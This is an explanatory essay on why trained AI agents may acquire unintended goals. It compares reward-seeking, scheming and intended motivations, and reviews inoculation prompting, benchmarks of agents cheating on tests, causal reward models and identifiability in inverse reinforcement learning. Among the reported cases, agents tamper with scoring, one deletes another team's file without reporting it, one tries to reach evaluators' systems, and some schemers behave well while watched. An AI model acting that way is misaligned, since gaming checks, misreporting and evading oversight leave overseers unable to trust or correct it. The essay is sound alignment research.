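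Invented numbers show how these motivations compare with the intended one. Suppose a programming task has ten tests and the reward model can add at most 4 points. On some tasks, one test is faulty and passes only if the answer is wrong. An agent that does what the user wants fails that test and reports the problem, and the reward model gives its report only 3 points. The other agents hard-code the wrong answer and write a confident report.

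| Motivation | What the agent wants | Reward when all tests are sound | Reward when one test is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Code that does what the user asked | 14 | 12 |
| Reward-seeking | High reward | 14 | 14 |
| Scheming | Power after training | 14 | 14 |
| Kludge | Passed tests and a pleased reward model | 14 | 14 |

The column for sound tests shows goal ambiguity, because the reward is correct and all four motivations receive the same amount. In the column for faulty tests, the reward is flawed, so training favours the unintended motivations, just as it favoured dishonest agents when the engineer made learnable mistakes.

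Developers need different remedies for these two problems. Correcting the faulty tests would remove the intended motivation's disadvantage, but it would only restore the four-way tie.

The disadvantage may also be small. If one task in a hundred has a faulty test, the intended agent receives about 0.14% less reward on average. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that an agent with mostly intended motivations could survive this disadvantage, perhaps with a few minor bad habits that appear only when a test is faulty. They also doubt that developers will train any real system until its behaviour is optimal.

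Training on a faulty test might even change the agent's beliefs. An agent that wants to please its developers, but loses points for refusing to insert the wrong answer, could come to believe that the developers want that answer. In training, it would behave exactly like an agent that has learned to want to pass tests. If the developers later convinced each agent that they dislike such answers, only the one with the mistaken belief would stop inserting them.

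### Breaking the tie

If several motivations earn the maximum reward, influences other than reward must determine which one the agent ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences *implicit priors*, by analogy with Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on prior beliefs as well as new evidence. The analogy also implies that the agent doesn't always end up with the motivation that earns the highest reward, since that motivation may have been very unlikely at the start.

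One such influence is *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict human text. During reinforcement learning, many current models probably never try some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Pretraining may also make the intended motivation more likely, because developers can describe that motivation in documents and make it very familiar to the model. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining to decline as companies do more reinforcement learning.

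Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general goal covers every situation and might take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of special motives. A related argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal would make an agent scheme, so far more schemers are possible. One reader of the essay objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless we account for which solutions neural networks tend to learn. That objection seems right, because we can infer little about how easily training reaches goals from the number we can describe.

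A prior favouring speed, by contrast, counts against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal. A reward-seeker can skip this step, and a kludge can skip most of the reasoning. Another reader asked whether speed belongs among the priors, since slowness should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen replied that a language model can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps in each pass through its network, and that the training method might tend somewhat towards shorter computations even when longer ones earn the same reward.

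A schemer may also become a reward-seeker during training. If it never has occasion to do anything except earn reward, its reasoning about the distant future goes unused and may gradually disappear.

A small mathematical model from 2026 treats part of this competition quantitatively. Let p be the probability that an agent approaches a task by reasoning about how to get reward. Let s be its average reward when it does so and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Its expected reward is then

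$$R = p\,s+(1-p)\,l$$

Training adjusts each of these quantities in proportion to how much the change would raise R. On a log-odds scale, which keeps each quantity between 0 and 1, the gradient is p(1 − p)(s − l) for p and (1 − p)l(1 − l) for the local skill, l. If p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4, the gradients are 0.00198 and 0.2376. The local skill therefore starts to improve 120 times as fast as p on this scale, and as it improves, the advantage of thinking about reward disappears.

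The result changes when the agent trains on many different tasks. Suppose that a habit of thinking about reward carries over completely between tasks, while the local skills don't carry over at all. The pressure on the habit then adds up across tasks, and with 120 of them it starts out as strong as the pressure on each local skill. If p is 0.001 instead, this takes 1,200 tasks. Simulations in which some tasks were more alike than others showed the same general pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over.

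Variety in training may therefore not lead an agent to the intended goal, because it also favours any other goal that is useful everywhere. But the model assumes that thinking about reward helps an agent get more of it, and that this skill transfers better than others. Nobody has measured either effect in a large language model. Arithmetic and careful reading also transfer well, and an agent can get better at them without thinking about its reward.

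### When developers select too

Before deploying a model, companies test it, talk to it, look for signs of bad motives and often train it again. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions paid too little attention to this process. Because of it, an agent's behaviour can affect its influence in deployment through the company's decisions as well as through reward, so maximizing reward is no longer the same as maximizing selection.

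Tests can also distinguish motivations that training couldn't. In an *honest test*, developers credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency. An *influence-seeker*, which wants to remain in use, should refuse. Most schemers should also refuse, because a model kept in the laboratory can't pursue its plans elsewhere.

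Ideally, this kind of testing selects for the intended motivation, but it may also select for agents whose bad motives are harder to notice. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes developers who repeatedly find that their models seek reward. The developers can deploy such a model anyway, train it until the warning signs disappear, or fall behind their competitors. Training against the warning signs could produce an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes the developers' offers.

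The January essay also splits reward-seeking into finer goals. In reinforcement learning, each action gets credit according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, and every action in the episode gets the same credit. An agent that wants a high total for the episode therefore behaves the same as one that, at each step, wants only the credit for that step. Redwood Research argues that the second kind of agent may be safer, because it could hardly seize power in a single action and might find it harder to coordinate a plot across steps. So someone might know that an agent seeks reward and still not know enough about its goal to judge how dangerous it is.

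Oliver Habryka raised a more basic objection in a comment, saying that the original essay leaves out reflection. A sufficiently capable AI may examine its motives, endorse only some of them, and change accordingly. Mallen has since said that reflection could be the main source of AI motivations, and that the essay should have made this omission clearer. Mallen also expects something like human culture to shape AI systems that share memories or messages, much as culture has given people many aims that natural selection never favoured directly.

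This limits what we can predict from the graph, but it doesn't make the intended goal any more certain. What an agent changes about itself depends on what it already wants, as with the model that valued making people dependent on it.

### Changing the instructions and keeping the behaviour

If the reward favours something developers don't want, they can try to correct the reward. They can also tell the model, during training only, to do the unwanted thing. This second method, called *inoculation prompting*, provides some of the best experimental evidence that identical behaviour in training can produce different motivations.

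Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2 on solutions to short Python problems. Each problem came with one visible test, and each solution cheated by returning the value that test expected. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given responses instead of rewarding its own. For the inoculated models, they kept the same solutions but added a sentence to each problem, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test. They then gave all the models new problems without the extra sentence and checked the answers against the visible test and two hidden ones.

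Models trained with the extra sentence cheated less and solved more problems than models trained without it. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than it had before any training, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write proper code. To test whether any change of wording would have the same effect, they also tried four irrelevant instructions, including one not to use the programming language C#, but these worked much worse.

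In terms of the table of motivations, inoculation changes what the user asked for but leaves the faulty test in place. An agent that follows instructions now has a reason to cheat, so it no longer loses points to agents that cheat for other reasons. By itself, this only makes their scores equal again. The experiments suggest that the model's existing tendencies then favour following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on a related method, gives a similar explanation, that inoculation links the bad behaviour to prompts the model won't normally see in use.

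Two of the other experiments by Wichers and colleagues had no flaw in the training signal. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers selected training reviews so that all those mentioning ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had a lower one. They tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings made it rely on this pattern *less* in the test, and the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

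In the other, a user proposed an answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the model learned to praise the user and then work through the solution. The user was always right in the training examples, so the model could have learned either to agree when the answer is correct or to agree every time. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the effect much weaker.

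The fourth experiment used rude but persuasive replies from Reddit. Across the experiments, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection when researchers used them in training. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for two others. This fits the idea that the instruction must explain the behaviour to keep the model from learning anything else from it.

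Supervised fine-tuning doesn't let the model discover cheating for itself, as a real coding agent might. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways, and that inoculation prompting reduced this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both findings in a simple open environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. It also found that using tests that the models couldn't cheat reduced the broader misalignment.

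In the same paper, the researchers tried to replace the prompt with a belief by training the model on synthetic documents meant to have the same protective effect. The model's answers suggested that it had accepted the documents' claims, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. Documents did influence what the model learned from reinforcement when they taught it a new association rather than contradicting an old one. So changing what a model appears to believe doesn't reliably change which motives training gives it, at least when the new belief conflicts with something it has already learned.

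An inoculated model also keeps some of what it was inoculated against. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, and could cheat by tampering with the file that checked their answer. Two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time in training with an inoculating sentence in the prompt, but almost stopped when the researchers removed it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the same method independently, found that inoculated models rarely showed the unwanted trait by default. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought out the trait, and "You write insecure code" also did to some degree.

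These models seem to have learned a policy that depends on the prompt. That may be good enough in practice, but it is weaker than replacing a bad goal with a good one. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. Early experiments also suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Developers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent before they can ask for it.

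### What a cheating rate measures

AI agents often cheat outside such experiments too. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks with opportunities to cheat. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

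Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have wanted to get a high score, to look successful, or simply to free up space. It may also have wrongly assumed that nobody needed the file. A schemer that expected a reward for finishing quickly could have done the same.

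*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explicitly separates cheating from intent. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model tried so persistently to get around it that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

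Asking the models about their motives didn't help much. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some admitted the action but considered it allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate solution. A model might make such statements because of a sincere misunderstanding, or because they resemble how people explain themselves.

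The rate of cheating also depends heavily on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, the rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. All of this happened after training, so the same weights can produce very different cheating rates depending on what the agent has just read.

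*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how far instructions can reduce cheating by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a rule against cheating, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved it. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web to probing the testing software.

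The strictest instructions changed both what the agent knew about the developers' wishes and what it could expect to gain. The lower rate of cheating could mean that most of the cheats had been misunderstandings, and that the models stopped once they knew the rules. But a reward-seeker would also stop if it believed that cheating led to automatic failure.

An experiment could vary these two things separately. Researchers could tell all the agents that cheating is forbidden, but tell some that the checker will catch it and others that the checker will still give it full marks. An agent that cares about the instructions should behave the same in both conditions, while a reward-seeker should cheat more in the second. An influence-seeker might behave well in both if it suspected that the researchers were watching. The comparison also works only if the agents believe what the researchers tell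 them, which becomes less likely once developers have used similar offers to train agents not to cheat.

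## Reward models that try to keep only the true causes of human preference

Some researchers think that agents end up with the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization) because of *causal confusion*, which means mistaking something that merely accompanies an outcome for its cause. On this view, an agent that identified the real causes of its reward would drop the proxy and keep the intended goal.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts a standard driving example. A learner observes a human driver whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it infers that braking is good when the light is on. The light doesn't cause the driver to brake, so a car that relied on it would be unsafe. Better causal learning would fix this mistake.

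The same diagnosis fits the agent that ran past the coin, and it suggests using a learner that prefers *invariant predictors*, which are features whose relation to the reward stays the same in every environment. Once the coin can move, touching it still brings reward but reaching the right end doesn't, so such a learner would choose the coin. This preference is an inductive bias, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a different inductive bias as one possible remedy where a correct training reward is not enough.

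The remedy only works if the features that predict the reward differ across training environments, which they didn't in the coin game. For the code checker, it would even select the proxy, the engineer's verdict, because only that verdict still predicts the reward when the engineer makes mistakes.

Tracing a reward to its causes can mean identifying which of a learner's actions produced it, or which features of the outcome did. Researchers have developed methods for both.

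### Which action earned the reward

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, test their method on a simple track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then passes apples that give varying rewards, and finally reaches a door. If it has the key, it opens the door and collects a treasure. Basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action according to all the reward that follows, so picking up the key also gets credit for the apples. These errors cancel out on average, but with enough apples the agent needs a very large number of attempts to learn that the key matters.

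*Counterfactual credit assignment* asks whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues measure how much action a, taken in situation s, contributed to a later rewarding outcome u:

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

Here π(a | s) is how often the policy takes the action in that situation, and p(a | s, u) is how often it took the action in the cases where the outcome followed. Suppose the agent picks up the key half the time. It picked up the key in every episode that ended with the treasure, so the contribution of picking it up is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and the contribution of leaving it is 0/0.5 − 1 = −1. Apples are equally common with and without the key, so either action's contribution to them is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. Training multiplies each reward by the contribution, so picking up the key gets no credit for the apples.

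The agent learned to fetch the treasure almost immediately when the key and door were 100 steps apart and training used exact values for the contributions. An agent trained with a basic policy-gradient method did not reliably learn to pick up the key in the same number of episodes.

How much an action seems to contribute to a reward depends on how the researchers describe the outcome. An older method measured contributions to reaching an exact state, which included whether the agent was holding the key. Picking up the key therefore seemed to contribute to every apple, because the agent could not have reached the state "eating an apple with a key in hand" without it. Describing outcomes only by the size of the reward avoids this problem, but works less well if an apple is worth as much as the treasure.

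Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, try to separate skill from luck more strictly. They replay an episode but replace some of the actions with what the policy would typically do, reusing the original chance events as long as the replay matches the original episode. Each action's credit is a weighted average of the difference it makes across all combinations of replacements. In one test case, the agent's first move leads either to a branch where its last move decides the reward or to a branch where a coin flip does. The last move on the coin-flip branch correctly gets no credit.

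Exact replays are rarely practical for language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that replaces one turn of a conversation with a default, estimates the reward that would have followed, and subtracts it from the actual reward. Another language model usually has to guess how the conversation would have continued, so the result depends on both the default and the model that guesses.

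These methods help agents learn faster, but they are not meant to choose between goals. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with correct contributions, their method changes the policy in the same direction on average as ordinary training. Li and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If two goals have the same optimal policies in training, they still do after every action has received the correct credit. In the game with keys and chests, for example, picking up keys would keep its full credit. Less noise in training might influence which of two tied goals a network acquires, but neither theorem gives a reason to expect the intended one.

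### Which feature earned the reward

Mistakes about features matter most when developers have no reward function to start with. They can show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual assumption is that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where r is the score that the reward model assigns. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to get high scores from the model.

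A reward model can make accurate predictions using the wrong features. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models directly on correct rewards, which should be easier than learning from human choices. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model relied mainly on the part of the screen that displays the score. In a grid where an agent had to reach a coloured block, the model learned to give a reward whenever no block was visible, because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When the researchers deleted the block, the model's output was close to 1. Agents trained on this learned reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a grid with two blocks. A wrong reward function can therefore be harmless until the environment contains a way to exploit it, such as an object that removes the blocks.

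Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied cases where the error was harmful. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program compared pairs of recordings of an expert policy run with varying amounts of random noise, and marked the one with the higher true reward as preferred. The reward models learned from 52,326 of these comparisons.

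| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the problem was not simply that reinforcement learning had failed to find high-scoring behaviour. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 on average and the good one 3.4. The arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recordings. None of the recordings showed anything like this spinning, so testing accuracy on new pairs of the same kind did not reveal the problem. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

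Speed is a non-causal correlate, and performance in the reaching task improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed such features from the model's input. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the model used a true cause, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but learned the wrong effect. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving it further back is always better. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A learner therefore has to identify which variables matter and also predict their effects at values outside its training data.

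The scratching task remained unsolved even with more data, a larger model, perfect preferences and no irrelevant features. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers supplied a variable for whether the robot had scratched successfully. A learner can also be unable to observe a cause of the preferences. When the feeding model couldn't observe the food, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A robot given the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited view.

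These were small networks, and Tien and colleagues suggested that choosing the comparisons more cleverly might help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried this in six simple grid tasks in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the recordings show agents going straight to the goal and stopping, calm water predicts success. A reward model that relies on calm water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

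Chen and colleagues' method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, asks a person to compare it with others, and inserts it into an ordered list, which yields comparisons with every other recording on the list. In a task with a row of lava, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because fewer runs learned the goal of calming the water. The gains were small in two other tasks, and with five runs per method, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as "not particularly strong". The method chooses only from existing recordings, so if every agent in them walks straight to the goal, people's rankings can't teach the model that calm water is worthless elsewhere.

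### Causal reward models for language models

Companies use reward models to train chatbots, and these models often favour long, well-formatted or flattering answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to make the reward *counterfactually invariant* to such a factor:

$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the factor had the value z. For length, this means an answer would get the same score if it were longer or shorter but otherwise equivalent.

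Checking this directly would require pairs of equivalent answers with different lengths, which are hard to write. Wang and colleagues instead sort the existing answers into groups by length and add a penalty during training when the distribution of scores differs between groups. Their causal diagram implies that any invariant reward model would have the same distribution of scores in every group, but this holds only if length is unrelated to the qualities it does not affect. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, a model that scores only accuracy will still give long answers higher scores, and the penalty will push it away from the right reward. A second version of the method compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers, which should reduce this problem.

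In an experiment on flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. For 92.7% of test prompts, a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. That share fell to 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the second version. The user in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot agrees with users' mistakes.

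Results for reviews were more mixed. When all the positive restaurant reviews in training mentioned prices, the second version almost eliminated the resulting bias and raised accuracy on reviews that mention prices from 71.5% to 99.0%. In the test with film reviews and music, the second version reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the basic penalty raised it to 88.4%.

This method needs someone to name the unwanted factor in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the wanted features instead. Their method, Crome, creates new training pairs in four steps:

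1. A language model reads a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and lists the qualities that should decide between answers, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to make one quality worse and leave the others alone. The original should beat this version.
3. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality. The new version should beat the original.
4. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither answers it.

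In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. To make the preferred answer less accurate, the language model changes it to say that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The layout stays the same, so the reward model has to learn from the content.

The ties teach the reward model what to ignore. If one answer is longer and more polished, but both are useless for the new question, length and polish should not earn it a higher score. The training loss for a tie is

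$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Crome raised the accuracy of a pairwise reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. On reWordBench, which adds changes such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 72.7%. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, it fell slightly, from 74.6% to 74.0%. We would expect this pattern if the standard model had been using correlates that help only on familiar data.

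Some of the improvement may come from the knowledge of the language model that writes the pairs. When a weaker language model wrote them, the scores were 85.2% and 67.9%, still well above those of the standard reward model but below the original results. Crome slows exploitation of the reward model but doesn't stop it. Srivastava and colleagues had a chatbot write several answers to harmful requests and used the reward model to choose the best. As the number of answers grew from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

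Later methods try to remove unwanted features inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a model that divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts. One part learns to predict preferences, while an opposing training signal removes information about reward from the other. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that adjusts neurons associated with five kinds of bias whenever a trained model scores an answer, without retraining it.

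Corrections can fail on unfamiliar data, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a correction for length increased one model's correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44 on a new benchmark. Developers can often remove non-causal correlates, but they need to test whether a given correction works where they need it.

### Causes of a rating and reasons for an answer

Calling length or flattery "spurious" obscures the fact that they can cause a rater's choice. In the causal diagram that Wang and colleagues use, an arrow runs directly from the unwanted factor to that choice, because human raters are biased. If someone adds a compliment to an answer and changes nothing else, raters become more likely to choose it.

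Suppose raters behave as if they gave an answer 2 points for being correct and 1 point for being flattering. Between two correct answers, only one of which is flattering, they choose the flattering one 73% of the time. Researchers who could run every possible experiment on these raters would recover both numbers exactly, and their perfect causal account of the ratings would include the point for flattery. A reward model without that point would predict the ratings less well but might be much closer to what the developers want. The developers would need a reason beyond the ratings themselves to leave the point out.

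If raters choose long answers only because those contain more information, answer length is a non-causal correlate of their preference, and a good causal analysis will discard it. But if padding an answer is enough to sway them, length is a cause, and someone has to decide that it shouldn't count.

Wang and colleagues make that decision by naming the unwanted factor, and explain in a footnote that "true" causality means what the user believes is true. In Crome, a language model decides. For the table about global warming, it gave accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and colleagues list length and formatting as typical spurious features. The weights are reasonable, since the user asked for a table, but they show that "causal" here means something like "relevant to what this user wants".

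This is a sensible way to build a reward model, since developers usually know that they don't want flattery and have no reason to make the model infer this from ratings. But the method works because somebody has added information about the goal. Some people who explain goal misgeneralization as causal confusion similarly propose describing tasks in words, because a single number can fit too many tasks. That may well help, but it also supplies the missing goal instead of deriving it from the causes of reward.

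Choosing between keys and chests, or between the truth and the examiner's verdict, requires the same extra judgement. That judgement is hardest to supply when nobody can check the answer. If the language model behind Crome is wrong about climate science, its "more accurate" rewrites will contain the error, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. The language model is then the examiner, and the agent may still learn to predict its verdict rather than the truth.

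### From a correct reward model to a policy

Even if a reward model scored every answer exactly as its developers wished, it would not determine what the trained agent wants. Tien and colleagues distinguish their robots, which failed because the learned reward was wrong, from the agent that ran past the coin, which had trained on the correct reward.

A chatbot could fail in the same way if the user's suggested answer is always right in training, as it was in one experiment by Wichers and colleagues. A perfect reward model would give a low score for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, but that score would never affect training.

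*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore applies the invariance requirement to the chatbot's own behaviour. If two prompts differ only in the demographic details of the person asking, the answers should have the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Standard reward models and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, do not enforce this. Equal scores would not guarantee it either, because two answers can get the same score while recommending different things.

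This kind of requirement constrains the chatbot only on the details that the researchers vary. A good reward model makes it easier to vary more details, since it can score situations that no person has rated, but developers still have to include those situations in training.

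## Varied training environments as a way to separate candidate goals

Tracing reward to its causes doesn't settle an agent's goal when the intended goal and a proxy both cause the reward. Developers can instead change the training environment until the two goals require different behaviour, as Koch and colleagues did when they moved the coin in some of their levels. With enough such changes, only an agent that pursues the intended goal would keep earning full reward. Researchers have worked out how many changes are enough, and of what kind, for the closely related problem of finding out what an agent wants by watching it in several environments.

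### What an observer can learn by changing the environment

In inverse reinforcement learning, the field that studies this problem, "reward function" means whatever the agent is maximizing, so it serves as a utility function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why an observer who knows how the environment works may still fail to infer the reward function.

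The first is *representational unidentifiability*. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so they are the same goal in different units and there is no need to tell them apart. An agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will always act like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In general, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change what the agent does.

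The second is *experimental unidentifiability*, where two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but different behaviour in some others. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only to reach x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y along the way. The observer can test this by rebuilding the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then heads for y, it must place some value on y. Goal ambiguity in training is a problem of this kind, so changing the environment can in principle remove it.

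An observer with complete control over the environment needs surprisingly few changes. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the places and has the agent choose, within each pair, where it would rather be. One environment can contain all of these choices at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the agent's favourite place. The observer finds the least favourite place in the same way. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst place. By adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, the observer learns where that place lies on the scale from worst to best. All the gambles can run in parallel, and each round halves the remaining uncertainty. The number of experiments therefore grows only with

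$$\log(d/\varepsilon)$$

where d is the number of places and ε the permitted error. For 1,000 places and an error of 1% of the scale, fewer than 30 experiments are enough.

Real experimenters can't move an agent instantly between any two places, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls. The agent lived in a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the observer's largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best choice of maze and settings. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible reduced this error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly generated mazes it was still 0.97 and seemed to have stopped falling. Amin and Singh suggest that the random mazes had by then revealed everything that mazes of that sort could, so more of them would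 not have helped much.

### Why a second environment can be enough

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose better actions more often, but not always. Such an agent takes an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets how random the agent is. Its preferences are easier to infer than those of an agent that always picks the best action, because how often it chooses an action reveals how strongly it prefers that action.

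Even so, one environment leaves a great deal open. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of action a in situation s, let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that s′ comes next, and let γ be the discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can pick any numbers v(s) at all for how valuable each situation is, and the reward function

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

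will make the observed behaviour optimal. With n situations and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the agent's behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free.

The trouble is that a choice reveals only the sum of what the agent gets now and what it expects later. A cut-down version of the game with keys and chests can illustrate this. An agent enters a room and either leaves at once, which is worth nothing to it, or picks up a key and opens a chest one step later. It discounts the future by 10% per step, and λ is 1. Suppose the observer sees it pick up the key 86% of the time. Picking up the key must then be worth about 1.8, so if k is the value of a key and c the value of opening a chest,

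$$k+0.9c=1.8$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. Now someone removes the chest, and the agent knows it.

| What the agent values | Key | Chest | Picks up the key, chest present | Picks up the key, chest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chests | 0 | 2 | 86% | 50% |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 86% | 71% |
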